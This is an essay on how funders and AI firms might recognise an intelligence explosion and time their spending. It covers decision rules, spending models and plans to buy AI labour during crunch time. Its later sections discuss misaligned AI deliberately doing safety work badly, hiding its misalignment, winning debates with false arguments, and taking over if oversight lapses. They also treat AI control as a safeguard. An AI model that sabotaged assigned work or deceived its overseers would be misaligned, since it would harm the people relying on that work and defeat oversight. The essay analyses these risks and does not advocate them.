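# Recognising an intelligence explosion in time to act, without committing resources too early

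## The choice between acting early and waiting for proof

An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI systems improve AI so fast that progress that used to take years happens in months or less. None has happened yet, and researchers disagree about whether one will. Foundations that fund work on the risks of AI and firms that build the most capable systems would both have to decide when to respond. If they wait until the evidence is indisputable, it may be too late for anything they do to help, but if they act on the first signs, a foundation may spend its whole endowment, or a firm may lose its lead to a rival, over an event that never comes.

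### How AI research could speed itself up

AI researchers propose changes to training methods, write the code, run experiments on expensive computing hardware and decide from the results what to try next. Automating AI research means having AI systems do this work, and the automation is full once the work no longer needs people. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes a feedback loop in which better AI systems amount to a larger and faster research workforce, and that workforce builds better AI systems. The loop can also run through hardware, but new chips need factories, which take years to build. An improved algorithm can be used in the next round of research almost at once, so most of the discussion concerns software.

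Whether AI-driven research speeds up depends on how quickly the research gets harder. Suppose a firm's AI systems do all of its research and need 12 months to make themselves twice as productive (the numbers are invented). If each further doubling takes the same amount of work, the next takes six months and the one after that takes three, so progress accelerates. If each doubling takes twice as much work as the last, each takes 12 months and progress stays steady. If each takes three times as much work as the last, the next takes 18 months and progress slows. Other limits could also slow progress. Experiments need computing hardware, which a firm cannot add as fast as it can add AI researchers; some tasks may be hard to automate; and a large training run can last three months or more, however capable the system that planned it.

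The statistician I. J. Good named the "intelligence explosion" and gave the idea its classic form sixty years ago. He defined an "ultraintelligent" machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, claimed that human survival depends on building such a machine early. His proviso, which people often omit when they retell the argument (though Gizmodo includes it), was that the machine must be docile enough to tell its makers how to keep it under control. Three years earlier, Good (1962) had imagined the effect on medicine and other pressing problems as "giant strides every month".

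Good's three steps show that improvement could continue without people, but they leave open whether each step takes a week or a decade, which is what a foundation or a firm most needs to know. They also start from a machine that already beats humans at everything, whereas today's version of the worry starts earlier, with systems that are good at AI research and perhaps mediocre at much else. AI firms usually call the loop in which AI improves AI "recursive self-improvement", and in *When AI builds itself* (2026) Anthropic warned that it could arrive before institutions are ready. The early stages are hard to measure. Anthropic reported in the same document that its engineers were producing about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as before, but added that this almost certainly overstates the real gain in productivity.

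### Takeoff, crunch time and response time

Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to far more capable AI. It is fast if it takes months and slow if it takes many years. Crunch time is a narrower period, covering the months around the start of an intelligence explosion, when AI can already do much useful work but is not yet beyond control. Ajeya Cotra, a senior adviser at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that, by default, about 12 months might pass between the automation of AI research and a superintelligence that nobody could control.

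Response time is the time between the first convincing sign of an explosion and the point when action no longer helps. It is shorter than the takeoff because convincing signs appear only after the takeoff has begun, and action stops helping before it ends. Suppose a takeoff lasts 12 months, the signs convince nobody until the end of month four, and nobody can control the systems by the end of month ten. Response time is then six months. If a foundation needs three months to approve a very large grant, only three months remain for the money to have an effect.

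People do not speed up along with the technology. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a 2025 paper from the research organisation Forethought, illustrates this by replaying the last century at ten times the speed, so that the Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev. The paper also describes measures, such as agreements to share power or the reform of slow institutions, that are feasible only if work on them starts before the explosion does, so waiting for a sign that it has begun would rule them out.

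### What acting would mean for a foundation and for a firm

A foundation has a limited endowment, so money it spends early is not available later. Acting early could mean making very large grants well ahead of its normal schedule. It could also mean buying AI labour, which is work done by AI systems and paid for as computing time or model access. This would be a big change for Open Philanthropy, where Cotra said more than 80% of grant money was going to human salaries. A foundation can also buy computing hardware, or shares that rise with the price of computing, so that it can still afford AI labour when demand is high. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Cotra, imagined dithering for a long time for fear of spending 10 billion dollars on early signs that came to nothing and having nothing left to show for it.

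An AI firm can act more directly, because it owns or rents the computing hardware and employs the researchers. Acting means moving hardware, staff and AI labour from building the next, more capable model to safety work (finding out whether the firm's systems do what people intend, and keeping them under control if they do not). Cotra guessed that firms would move too little, and that a firm with AI labour equivalent to 100,000 very able people might put 100 of them on safety because its rivals would be close behind.

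A firm can also slow down. In late November 2026 Anthropic postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next Claude model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. It also introduced a 14-day wait before a new model may help to improve later ones (Gangwar, 2026, *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*). Its shares rose on the news (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). So a short delay need not frighten investors, though a share price is a poor measure of how much ground a firm has lost to its competitors.

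Building data centres is also a form of action, and the least reversible one on the list. Construction takes so long that a firm that wants the capacity during crunch time must order it before there is any evidence of an intelligence explosion. The firm can wait until crunch time to decide how to use the capacity, since the same machines can run safety research or speed up the explosion.

### Four outcomes and a break-even rule

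The decision can be simplified to one choice, whether to act now or wait, and one unknown, whether an explosion comes. Two of the four possible outcomes are mistakes. A false alarm is acting on signs of an explosion that does not come, or comes much later, and its loss is C. A late start is waiting for better evidence and then acting when too little time is left, and its loss is L. Each loss is measured against the better choice in the same circumstances, so the two correct decisions have zero loss.

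| | An explosion comes soon | No explosion, or one much later |
|---|---|---|
| Act now | In time: 0 | False alarm: C |
| Wait | Late start: L | Right to wait: 0 |

Let *p* be the probability that an explosion comes soon. Acting goes wrong only if there is no explosion, so its expected loss is (1 − *p*) × C. Waiting goes wrong only if there is one, so its expected loss is *p* × L. Acting is the better bet when

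(1 − *p*) × C < *p* × L.

Add *p* × C to both sides and the condition becomes C < *p* × (C + L), or

*p* > C / (C + L).

If a false alarm causes a loss of 1 and a late start a loss of 9, the break-even probability that the alarm is real is 10%. At 20%, acting has an expected loss of 0.8 and waiting 1.8, so it is better to act even though the alarm is probably false. At 5%, the expected losses are 0.95 and 0.45, so it is better to wait. The break-even probability depends only on the ratio of the two losses. It is 50% if they are equal and 1% if a late start is 99 times as bad. Someone who thinks an explosion unlikely can therefore still favour acting, and a lack of proof does not by itself settle whether to act.

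It is easy to use the wrong values for *p* and L. The probability has to refer to the period in which the action would still be useful. Someone who is 90% sure of an explosion eventually, but gives it 5% in the next two years, should use 5% when deciding about computing time that expires in two years. L has to be the harm that acting now would have prevented, which may be much less than the total harm of an explosion gone wrong. If a takeoff is so fast that early action has only a one-in-three chance of working, an L of 9 shrinks to 3 and the break-even point rises from 10% to 25%. L also depends on whose losses are counted. A firm bears the losses from a false alarm itself, while most of the harm from a late start falls on other people. If the firm counts only a tenth of that harm as its own, L drops from 9 to 0.9 and the break-even point rises from 10% to about 53%. With the same evidence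 and the same *p*, the firm would still be waiting long after an organisation that counted everyone's losses had acted.

The larger problem with the rule is that it allows only a single choice between committing everything and committing nothing. A foundation or firm can commit some resources now and decide on the rest later. In the example, it could first prepare, by drafting contracts for AI labour and agreeing on who may approve a huge grant, and then decide separately whether to spend the money. Suppose preparation has a C of 0.1 and prevents 4 of the 9 units of harm, while spending has a C of 0.9 and prevents the other 5. Preparation is then worthwhile at any probability above about 2.4%, but spending only above about 15%. At *p* = 10%, committing everything and committing nothing both have an expected loss of 0.9. Preparing without spending reduces it to 0.59.

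Waiting can also bring information. At *p* = 20%, the rule favours acting at once, with an expected loss of 0.8. But if three more months would show for certain whether an explosion was under way, and the delay would add 2 units of harm if one was, the expected loss from waiting would be only 0.2 × 2 = 0.4. Waiting is better as long as the delay would add less than 4 units. If the proof comes only after the response time has run out, the delay adds the full 9 units, and acting at once is better. The same reasoning can justify spending early when doing so preserves later choices. According to Clark's summary in *Import AI 473*, the research institute RAND has advised the US government to spend money now to keep options open, because so much about the course of takeoff is unknown.

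### Four answers and three disputes

The choice is pressing in late 2026 because AI systems already do a good part of AI research. Chan and colleagues cite figures showing that the share of Anthropic's research and development work that AI systems completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March to 26% in August. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the evaluator METR estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace. Neither figure proves that an intelligence explosion has begun, but anyone whose break-even point is 10% would need to act before there is proof.

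People who take the problem seriously have given four main answers. One is to spend steadily now, on the view that no clear warning will ever come and that much useful work needs years. Another is to hold a reserve for crunch time and spend it then on AI labour, as Cotra proposed for her own foundation. A third, aimed mostly at firms, is to set thresholds in advance. These are levels of capability or speed at which a firm has said it will take certain steps, so that nobody has to decide what to do for the first time under pressure. The last is to wait, because the early signs probably mislead. Scepticism like that in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, by the futurist Ramez Naam (2026), supports this answer, since a low enough *p* makes waiting right even when a late start would be very harmful.

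The four answers reflect different views on three questions. The first is whether anyone, even inside the firms, can detect an explosion as it starts. Without some sign to trigger them, a reserve and a threshold are both useless. The second is how much time there would be to respond. With a year, a foundation could still change its procedures and spend a reserve well, but with two weeks it could use only what it had already paid for. The third is how large C and L are. They may differ between a foundation, which can at least keep its money for another year, and a firm, which may never regain a lead it has given up.

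## Spend steadily now, because no clear alarm will come

The case for spending steadily begins with a 2017 argument by Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first researchers to warn that advanced AI could be dangerous. He claimed that there is no fire alarm for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can. He thought a fire alarm was poor evidence of a fire, since most alarms are false and smoke coming under a door is a better sign. People leave the building anyway because everyone knows that everyone else has heard the alarm, so nobody looks foolish for walking out. Yudkowsky expected no event in AI to have that effect until AGI was already running.

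Yudkowsky relied on an experiment that the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley ran in 1968. They gave students a questionnaire and then let smoke into the room. Students who were alone reacted 75% of the time, but those beside two actors who pretended not to care reacted 10% of the time. When three real students sat together, five groups out of eight did nothing, even after the smoke made them cough. Yudkowsky put this down to embarrassment, because each student tries to look calm while checking on the others, and sees calm faces. Katja Grace (2021) of the research group AI Impacts points out that Latané and Darley leaned towards a slightly different explanation, that the calm of the others led people to misread the smoke as harmless. The difference matters to a foundation because embarrassed staff already suspect the truth and need permission to act on it, while staff who have misread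 the signs need evidence from someone outside the group.

The smoky room test lasted minutes, while technologies develop over decades, so Yudkowsky added cases from history. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he supervised the first one. These cases are hand-picked, and a fair count would include technologies that experts did see coming, but they show that a technology two years away can feel the same to an expert as one fifty years away. Yudkowsky once asked a panel of AI researchers who had been agreeing that AGI was far off to name the least impressive thing they were confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, he got two hesitant answers.

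If no sign will ever settle the matter, a funder who waits for one will start too late or never. Yudkowsky saw this on a small scale with people who told his institute they would donate "next year". When that year came, they were quite often still planning to donate the year after. And if everyone did come to agree that AGI was close, other funders would give at the same time, and one foundation's grants would matter less.

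One of his predictions has held up well. He imagined sceptics, shortly before the end, objecting that no AI could write a computer science paper or hold a truly sensible conversation. AI systems now do both, but researchers still disagree about whether an intelligence explosion is near.

### Whether anyone needs an alarm

Grace tentatively agrees with Yudkowsky that fear of looking frightened makes people too slow to respond to danger, and she takes no position on whether AGI will have an alarm. But she doubts that fire alarms work the way he describes, or that people need one. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, people surrounded by actors stay in their seats even though a fire alarm is ringing too. When a Woolworths store caught fire in 1979, ten people died, all of them in the restaurant, where customers had been unwilling to leave their meals. She guesses that alarms mostly help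 by waking people up, or by making it clear that someone in authority will be annoyed with anyone who stays.

In her account, people usually escape danger through ordinary conversation. One person asks whether anyone else can smell something, another goes to look, and concern builds. She thinks the same thing happened with the ozone hole and recombinant DNA, where a few worried scientists warned others despite opposition from colleagues. So someone who learns that there will be no alarm for AGI should keep following the evidence, correcting for the bias towards looking relaxed, rather than rush to act as if all future evidence will be useless.

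Yudkowsky's view implies that a funder should choose a spending rate from today's probabilities and not expect to learn much more, while Grace's implies starting at some rate and raising it as the evidence builds up. Coefficient Giving, the largest funder in the field, has done something closer to what Grace's view implies. Most of its money comes from Cari Tuna and her husband, the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. In Stanford PACS's 2026 interview *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, Tuna said that no single argument had persuaded her to treat AI as urgent. She had watched the evidence accumulate and trusted the colleagues closest to it. In March, Alexander Berger warned in Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) that its AI giving might not increase dramatically this year, but by September it was on track to nearly triple.

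Still, Coefficient Giving made its first AI safety grants in 2015, so the evidence took about a decade to have this effect. The hazards on Grace's list also gave people years to talk. She admits that this process "doesn't look obviously up to the challenge" of AI, and having only a few months to respond would leave very little time for it. She also observes, more hopefully, that people build fire alarms. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests building one for AI by agreeing in advance that the explosion has started once AI does, for example, 50% of the work of machine learning researchers.

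### How the spending models work

A funder who knows that no alarm will come has no reason to wait for one, but must still decide whether to spend 3% of its capital a year or 30%. Two mathematical models address that choice. Both assume that work is useful only if it is done before AGI arrives.

The independent researcher Michael Dickens built the simpler model, in which a single funder controls all the money for AI safety. Once a decade, the funder decides how much to spend and invests the rest in the market. AGI arrives at an uncertain date, and making it safe takes an uncertain amount of research. If the funder has paid for enough research by then, humanity survives and the funder gets a benefit equal to the logarithm of its remaining money. Otherwise, everyone dies and the benefit is zero. Spending early protects against an early arrival, while saving pays for more research in total and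 leaves more to give away afterwards.

If AGI has a 50% chance of arriving by 2050, the best spending rate peaks at about 3% of capital a year. If that 50% point is a century away, the funder should spend nothing for fifty years and then about 1% a year. If it is only a decade away, the best rate is 5% a year for the first decade, then 1–2% if AGI has still not arrived.

Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, built a more detailed model with a different goal. Their funder cares only about the probability that AGI goes well. For each possible arrival time *t*, they multiply the probability of arrival at that time, p(t), by the probability of success given the work done by then, Q(t), and add up the results:

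U = ∫ p(t) · Q(t) · e^(−0.02t) dt

The last factor discounts a success by about 2% for each year it lies in the future, because another catastrophe might happen first and make the work pointless.

Money affects Q through two stocks. One is research, which includes technical knowledge and skilled researchers. The other is influence over the companies that build AI, gained through personal connections or through policy. If *M* is money, *R* research and *I* influence, and the funder spends *a* a year on research and *b* on influence, then with the pair's best guesses filled in:

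dM/dt = rM − a − b

dR/dt = a^0.3 − 0.03R

dI/dt = c · b^0.2 · I^0.3 − 0.25I

In the first line, money grows at rate *r* and shrinks with spending. In the second, research becomes outdated at about 3% a year. Influence fades much faster, losing half its value in under three years. It also gets more expensive as others compete for it, which the factor *c* captures. Research and influence combine into a measure of preparedness. Q, the probability of success, rises with preparedness along an S-shaped curve, barely at first, then steeply, then slowly again.

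The case for steady spending depends largely on the exponent of 0.3, which means that doubling a year's research spending produces only 1.23 times as much research. Suppose a funder has 100 units of money and ignores interest. Spending 10 units a year for ten years produces 10 × 10^0.3, or about 20 units of research. Spending all 100 in one year produces 100^0.3, or about 4 units, a fifth as much. Interest changes this little, because an 8.5% return increases the next year's research by only about 2.5%.

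Cook and Corlouer solved the equations numerically for nine combinations of arrival date and difficulty. These are the best average rates for 2022 to 2030, as a share of capital per year:

| Difficulty of making AGI safe | Median arrival 2030 | Median arrival 2040 | Median arrival 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | 8% | 5% |

The bottom row has the widest spread because of the S-shaped curve. When the problem is hard and the deadline close, only very fast spending can reach the steep part of the curve in time. With decades to go, it is better to let the money grow and reach the steep part later.

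Cook and Corlouer concluded that funders should spend at least 5% of their capital a year, and estimated that they were actually spending at most 3%. The 3% figure depends on a guess about how much money was meant for AI. Open Philanthropy spent $80 million on AI risk in 2021, when its donors had committed about $17.8 billion to all causes. Cook and Corlouer assumed that at least a sixth of the $17.8 billion was for AI, which gives a rate a little under 3%. If all of it were counted, the rate would be less than 0.5%.

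Choosing the wrong rate also matters much more in some cases than in others. Compared with spending a constant 4% a year, the best schedule raises the model's measure of success by 39% in the medium case with a 2030 median, but by less than 2% in the hard case with a 2050 median. A funder who expects AGI to be far off loses little by spending slowly.

### Why the rates differ so much

The largest source of the gap is how much each funder values leftover money. Dickens's funder values the logarithm of the money it has left after AGI arrives. The logarithm falls without limit as that money approaches zero, so this funder never spends everything. In an earlier draft, Dickens gave leftover money no value, and the best spending rate was much higher, sometimes 100% of the budget. Cook and Corlouer's funder has no use for leftover money, which suits a foundation that exists only to prevent a catastrophe.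 A foundation that also pays for malaria treatment has other uses for its money, so it should spend at a rate somewhere between the two.

The best spending rate also depends on how fast the money grows. Dickens assumed ordinary market returns, while Cook and Corlouer assumed growth of 20% a year, falling towards 8.5% over the following decade. At 20% growth, a funder can spend 12% a year and still get richer. Cook and Corlouer based the 20% on the recent growth of fortunes pledged to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible. More than half of the $32.3 billion they counted belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed a few weeks after they published. With lower growth, their best rate falls but stays above what funders were spending.

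The models also differ on rushed spending. In Dickens's model, a funder can turn any sum into research instantly, so saving up and spending everything in a rush carries no penalty. In Cook and Corlouer's model the penalty is severe, as the example with 100 units shows.

The highest rates also depend on a funder being sure which cell of the table applies to it. Cook and Corlouer's model has around 40 inputs, and Cook said he had spent "at least five minutes thinking about each, sometimes no more". A month after publication, they added a version that draws most of the inputs at random from ranges of plausible values. In that version, the best constant spending rate was 4–6% a year. If the rate could change once, in 2030, the best plan was to spend about 8% a year before and 6% after. These results came from few samples, but they bring the two models' recommended rates close together. A funder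 who is unsure about most of the inputs has good support for spending about 5% a year, and would need to be confident that timelines are short to justify 30%.

In September 2026, Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reported that many experts had brought their forecasts forward, some to within the next few years. In Dickens's model, a median forecast of ten years raises the best spending rate from 3% to 5%. He could not properly test a median of four years because the model's funder makes decisions only once a decade. In Cook and Corlouer's medium case, moving the median from 2040 to 2030 raises the rate from 12% to 30%. The effect is probably larger today, because 2030 was eight years away when they wrote and is now about four.

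Spending at a high rate is costly if the forecast is wrong. A fund that started spending 30% of its capital a year in late 2022, and earned 8.5% on the rest, would have about 33% of its money left now and 11% by late 2030. Had it spent 5% a year instead, it would have grown by about 13% by now.

Cook and Corlouer also tested the effect of an alarm. In one run, the funder learns six months ahead that AGI is coming and spends 10% of its money in that time. Success, on their measure, rises by 36%, and the best rate of spending before the alarm also goes up. This is probably because they assumed that money spent at the last minute would buy very little. They set the exponent for research in that period at 0.05, so a fund a tenth of the size would still buy 89% as much. They also assumed that earlier research would make the final months more productive. In the version with random inputs, last-minute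 money was as productive as earlier money, and they expected the alarm to lower the best rate instead.

The case for spending now depends heavily on how much money could achieve in the final months. In 2022, Cook and Corlouer doubted that anyone outside a few AI labs would be able to do useful research in those months. They added that a funder who expects to have highly capable AI tools by then should assume much better returns. People who would save money for the final months do expect to have such tools.

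### Work that takes years

Both models treat a year of research as worth about the same whenever it happens. Toby Ord, a philosopher then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argued that its value depends greatly on the kind of work and its timing. Research on a distant danger suffers from what he called nearsightedness. Someone might spend ten years on the wrong risk, or on a problem that better tools would later make easy. He thought it plausible that specific research done early was worth less than a tenth of the same research done later.

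Other kinds of work gain from an early start. Correcting a wrong course does more good the sooner it happens. Skills learned early are worth more because people have longer to use them. An hour spent recruiting early might produce a hundred hours of work later. Some research has to happen in sequence, so extra money at the end cannot make up for a late start. Ord was less sure how much this last point mattered, because the examples he knew from business involved delays of at most a couple of years.

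His advice was to build up people, skills and organisations first and leave most of the specialist research for later. At the time, the experts in one survey put even odds on human-level AI by 2040. Forecasts are now shorter, and by the same reasoning a funder who expects AGI by 2030 should move money towards direct research sooner than Ord advised. Nearsightedness is a smaller problem because researchers can now test safety methods on systems that resemble the dangerous ones, and recruitment has fewer years to produce results. Cook and Corlouer's second model, which separates building capacity from using it up, supports a similar conclusion. In that model, the best rate for using up capacity is at most about 3% a year if the median forecast is 2040 or 2050, and 5–10% if it is 2030.

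Owen Cotton-Barratt gave Ord another reason not to leave research too late. If the danger comes early, few people will have worked on it by then, so each extra researcher makes more of a difference. Early research hedges against that case, even for someone who thinks a later date is more likely.

MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, is an example of the growth Ord had in mind. It began as a student side project, which Coefficient Giving supported with a $250,000 grant in 2019. Its first cohort had five fellows. It now runs several cohorts a year of around 100 people, and it reports that more than 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security. This is a funder's favourite success, and the account leaves out the grants that led nowhere. But no sum of money could train those people in the last six months before AGI.

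*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives a different reason for haste, which is that some opportunities will disappear before advanced AI can help with them. It therefore argues against working only on AI safety and leaving every other problem to superintelligence. Some problems can be left, and a foundation would gain little by paying chemists to search by hand for drugs that AI may soon find much faster. But sometimes waiting loses the chance altogether. Governments are setting the first norms on autonomous weapons now, and early norms can last. The main international agreement on outer space has lasted nearly 60 years with almost no changes. Replacing a chief executive can take months or years, so whoever runs an AI firm when the explosion starts will probably still run it when it ends.

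The paper gives the example of a deal that is possible only while nobody knows who will win. Two rivals racing to build superintelligence might agree beforehand to share the benefits, because a guaranteed 20% of the resources is worth more to either of them than a 20% chance of controlling everything. Once one side has won, it has no reason to sign. A foundation can pay people to draft such a deal and work out how each side could check that the other was keeping to it. This work costs little, but it is useless unless it is done before one side wins.

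### How fast the main funders are spending

Spending on AI safety has risen steeply. Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and building up the field in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. It expects to pass $1 billion in 2026, and in August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025. One reason it gives is that forecasts of AI timelines have shortened. Another is that organisations need time to hire and plan, so money now is worth more to them than money in two years.

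The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest for people seeking or giving grants, lists the other large funders. Many of its figures are estimates. Longview's 2026 total, for example, comes from doubling its growth in the first half of the year.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Staff on AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400m | $1bn | 70 |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60m | $350m | 13 |
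| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250m | 2 |
| Macroscopic | $30m | $100m | 8 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35m | $30m | 8 |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10m | $20m | 2 |

Together these six expect to give about $1.75 billion in 2026, more than three times their 2025 total, although some money may be counted twice. The bulletin's 2025 figure for Coefficient Giving is higher than the organisation's own because the bulletin adds up the public grants from two of the organisation's funds.

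To compare this with the models, we need to know how much capital the money comes from. Fortune's *Meet the millennial Meta cofounder and ex-journalist wife* (2025) put Tuna and Moskovitz's fortune at $20 billion and their giving to all causes in 2025 at more than $600 million, or about 3%. Coefficient Giving's $1 billion for AI in 2026 would be 5% of the whole fortune. It would be 30% of the part meant for AI if that part is a sixth of the fortune, as Cook and Corlouer assumed, or 15% if it is a third, which is about AI's share of what Coefficient Giving directed in 2025. These three 2026 rates are somewhat too high, because part of the money comes from other donors and commitments can cover several years. For example, a recent $68 million grant to the research group Epoch AI runs for three years. Even so, the field's largest funder has probably moved from below Cook and Corlouer's minimum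 to well within their range. Tuna told Stanford PACS that she and Moskovitz are approaching a "spend-down rate", at which giving shrinks the fortune.

She also gave an example of the harm waiting can do. Her team identified lead poisoning as a promising cause in 2019 but acted slowly, partly because it chose to wait for more data, while children went on suffering irreversible harm. The parallel is imperfect because lead was already doing measurable harm, so delay meant a definite amount of further harm. With an intelligence explosion, a funder has to spend before it knows whether there is any harm to prevent.

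The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, plans to give away $1 billion across all its causes in 2026. *USD1 billion is not enough* argues that it should sell shares and spend much faster, particularly if OpenAI is right that superintelligence is close. But the bulletin counts only two people working on the foundation's AI safety grants, which comes to $125 million per person, compared with about $14 million at Coefficient Giving.

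Staff time is the main practical limit on spending faster. Coefficient Giving calls it the main obstacle to scaling up, and has responded by making larger grants with fewer checks. A typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides the investigator, and one $10 million grant went through 12 days after the first conversation. Larger and quicker grants use less staff time per dollar, but they leave less time to notice a bad idea. According to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, each grantmaker not hired usually leaves millions of dollars sitting in an account for another year. So even a foundation determined to spend now may reach crunch time with a lot of money unspent, and will need a plan for using it.

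## Hold a reserve and spend it on AI labour at crunch time

A foundation with money left at crunch time could use it to buy AI labour. Ajeya Cotra thinks foundations should plan for this, and that the right amount might be billions of dollars within a few months. She explained the idea to Rob Wiblin in an 80,000 Hours interview recorded in October 2025 and published in February 2026. She has since moved from Open Philanthropy to METR, according to Wiblin.

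Once AI has nearly automated AI research, the leading firms will have an enormous supply of AI labour, and by default almost all of it will go into building better AI. Cotra wants to redirect as much of it as possible to work that would protect people from later generations of AI. Firms can do this with their own systems, but a foundation would have to pay for the labour. She thinks that by then AI may do better work than most of the people a foundation supports. If so, the foundation should spend most of its grant money on computing instead of salaries.

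### What the reserve would pay for

Cotra puts alignment research first because each generation of AI would help to build and check the next. Alignment research aims to make AI systems honest and get them to do what people intend. In cyber defence, AI that is good at finding security flaws could help to patch power grids and weapons systems before attackers used similar AI to break in. In biological defence, AI could help to detect new pathogens, develop treatments and speed up the manufacture of protective equipment. She also wants AI to improve collective decisions, for example by finding policies that most people could accept, or terms for a deal between the United States and China.

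People have often used a technology to deal with the problems it caused. For example, when criminals got cars, the police got them too. Cotra likes this comparison but admits that AI is a harder case because, unlike cars, it could speed up every other technology and leave people perhaps a year to adapt.

A foundation should start buying protective work from AI as soon as the work is good enough to be useful, and Cotra agrees that nobody should put everything off until crunch time. But she gives two reasons to expect the largest purchases to come during crunch time. There will be little time left, so work that produces results quickly will be worth more than work that takes years. And AI that is good at AI research can help to train systems for the areas where AI is still weak, such as biological defence or moral philosophy.

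The plan contradicts Cook and Corlouer's assumption that last-minute money would buy very little research. If the exponent for such spending were 0.7 instead of their 0.05, ten times as much money would buy five times as much research. Their low figure makes sense if research depends on people, because a foundation cannot find and train thousands of researchers in six months, but it could start thousands of copies of an AI system in a day. *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, a Forethought podcast episode with the philosopher Will MacAskill and his colleague Tom Davidson, also argues that AI capable of really replacing human labour would remove the hiring bottleneck that slows organisations' growth.

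Some problems would take time however much AI labour a foundation bought. Cotra's example is a theoretical problem that needs several insights, each building on the one before. To take invented numbers, suppose there are four insights, and each needs 100 weeks of one AI researcher's work and at least two weeks of calendar time for experiments and checking. Ten AI researchers would finish in 40 weeks and a hundred would finish in eight. A thousand would also need eight weeks, so the extra money would achieve nothing. MacAskill worries that philanthropy could hit the same kind of limit, if spending huge sums well depends on learning from real-world experience.

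### Enough time, and AI with the right skills

Cotra's plan needs a period of at least six months to a year in which AI is already very useful but still controllable, and people have to notice that period approaching. She would look mainly for evidence that research inside AI firms had sped up. If AI went from roughly human-level to far beyond in days or weeks, she thinks people probably would not even notice in time.

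The plan is more likely to work if the explosion comes late. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* suggests that if AI research isn't fully automated until about 2045, takeoff will probably be slower than if that happens soon, and there may be a lot of human-level AI labour to use while it lasts. So a foundation that expects an explosion within two or three years has less reason to rely on a reserve than one that expects it in twenty.

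The AI also has to be useful for something besides AI research. Cotra describes an unlucky order of events in which AI becomes brilliant at making later models learn more efficiently but stays poor at everything else. A foundation would then know that it was crunch time but have no useful AI labour to buy. Wiblin objected that such a narrow system would not be very dangerous. Cotra replied that it could speed up research for six months or a year, then find a training method that produced a far more general and dangerous system.

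This now looks less likely for technical work. Resolution, a nonprofit that works on aligning superintelligence, pointed in its launch announcement to the rapid improvement of coding agents since late 2025 and to progress in mathematics, including the disproof of a conjecture by Paul Erdős about distances between points. Cotra had called it plausible that AI would become very good at mathematical research, and said that a funder should then move its technical grants towards mathematics. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *It's Crunch Time* (2026), she wrote in March 2026, about two weeks after her interview came out, that she had underestimated AI capabilities again.

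We can be less confident that AI labour will help with biological defence and collective decisions. Cotra expects AI to be best at tasks where success is quick to recognise. Coding is easy to train because a program can be tested quickly. People can also rate a proposal in a few minutes, but they need a year to find out whether an AI can carry out a one-year plan. A foundation might therefore get an excellent design for a protective mask but no help making a billion of them. AI might also learn to design dangerous viruses before it can do much to defend people against them.

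### Whether the AI would do the work honestly

Wiblin suggested that misaligned AI, whose aims conflict with what people want, would be a problem mainly for alignment research, and that a foundation could still use it for other work. Cotra disagreed, because such an AI could have reasons to undermine other work too. An AI that wanted to be able to threaten people with a biological weapon, for example, would have a reason to do biological defence badly. It would also have a reason not to help people think more clearly, since they might then realise that it was misaligned.

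Having people check everything the AI does would slow the work down and waste much of the advantage of AI labour, but stopping the checks might give the AI the chance to take over. Cotra is fairly optimistic about a middle course called AI control, which tries to get useful work safely out of systems that may not be trustworthy. Her optimism covers early systems that are good at particular tasks, but not superintelligence.

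Geoffrey Irving, Resolution's chief scientist, is less confident. He told 80,000 Hours that no current method for getting AI systems to supervise themselves as they become stronger definitely works at scale. One difficulty came up in experiments that Beth Barnes ran with human debaters at OpenAI. Two people argued about the answer to a physics problem in front of a judge who did not know it. The dishonest debater could win with a false argument so complicated that neither debater could find the flaw. The honest debater might suspect a flaw, but the dishonest one could demand to know where it was. Irving said that researchers still have no good solution.

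This matters to a foundation because it could end up with a large amount of AI-written safety research without knowing which parts are right. Resolution is not confident that automated alignment research will work in time, even if the AI is not scheming, because some mistakes of judgement are very hard to catch. It hopes to filter out false progress by testing ideas with mathematics and experiments. The same reasoning suggests spending the reserve first on work that is easy to check, such as proofs and security patches, though that leaves out much of what Cotra wants done.

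### Whether firms would still sell their best models

During an intelligence explosion, a firm could keep its best systems for itself. Or it could keep selling them, but at a price no foundation could pay, because it can't use the processors that serve customers to train more powerful systems.

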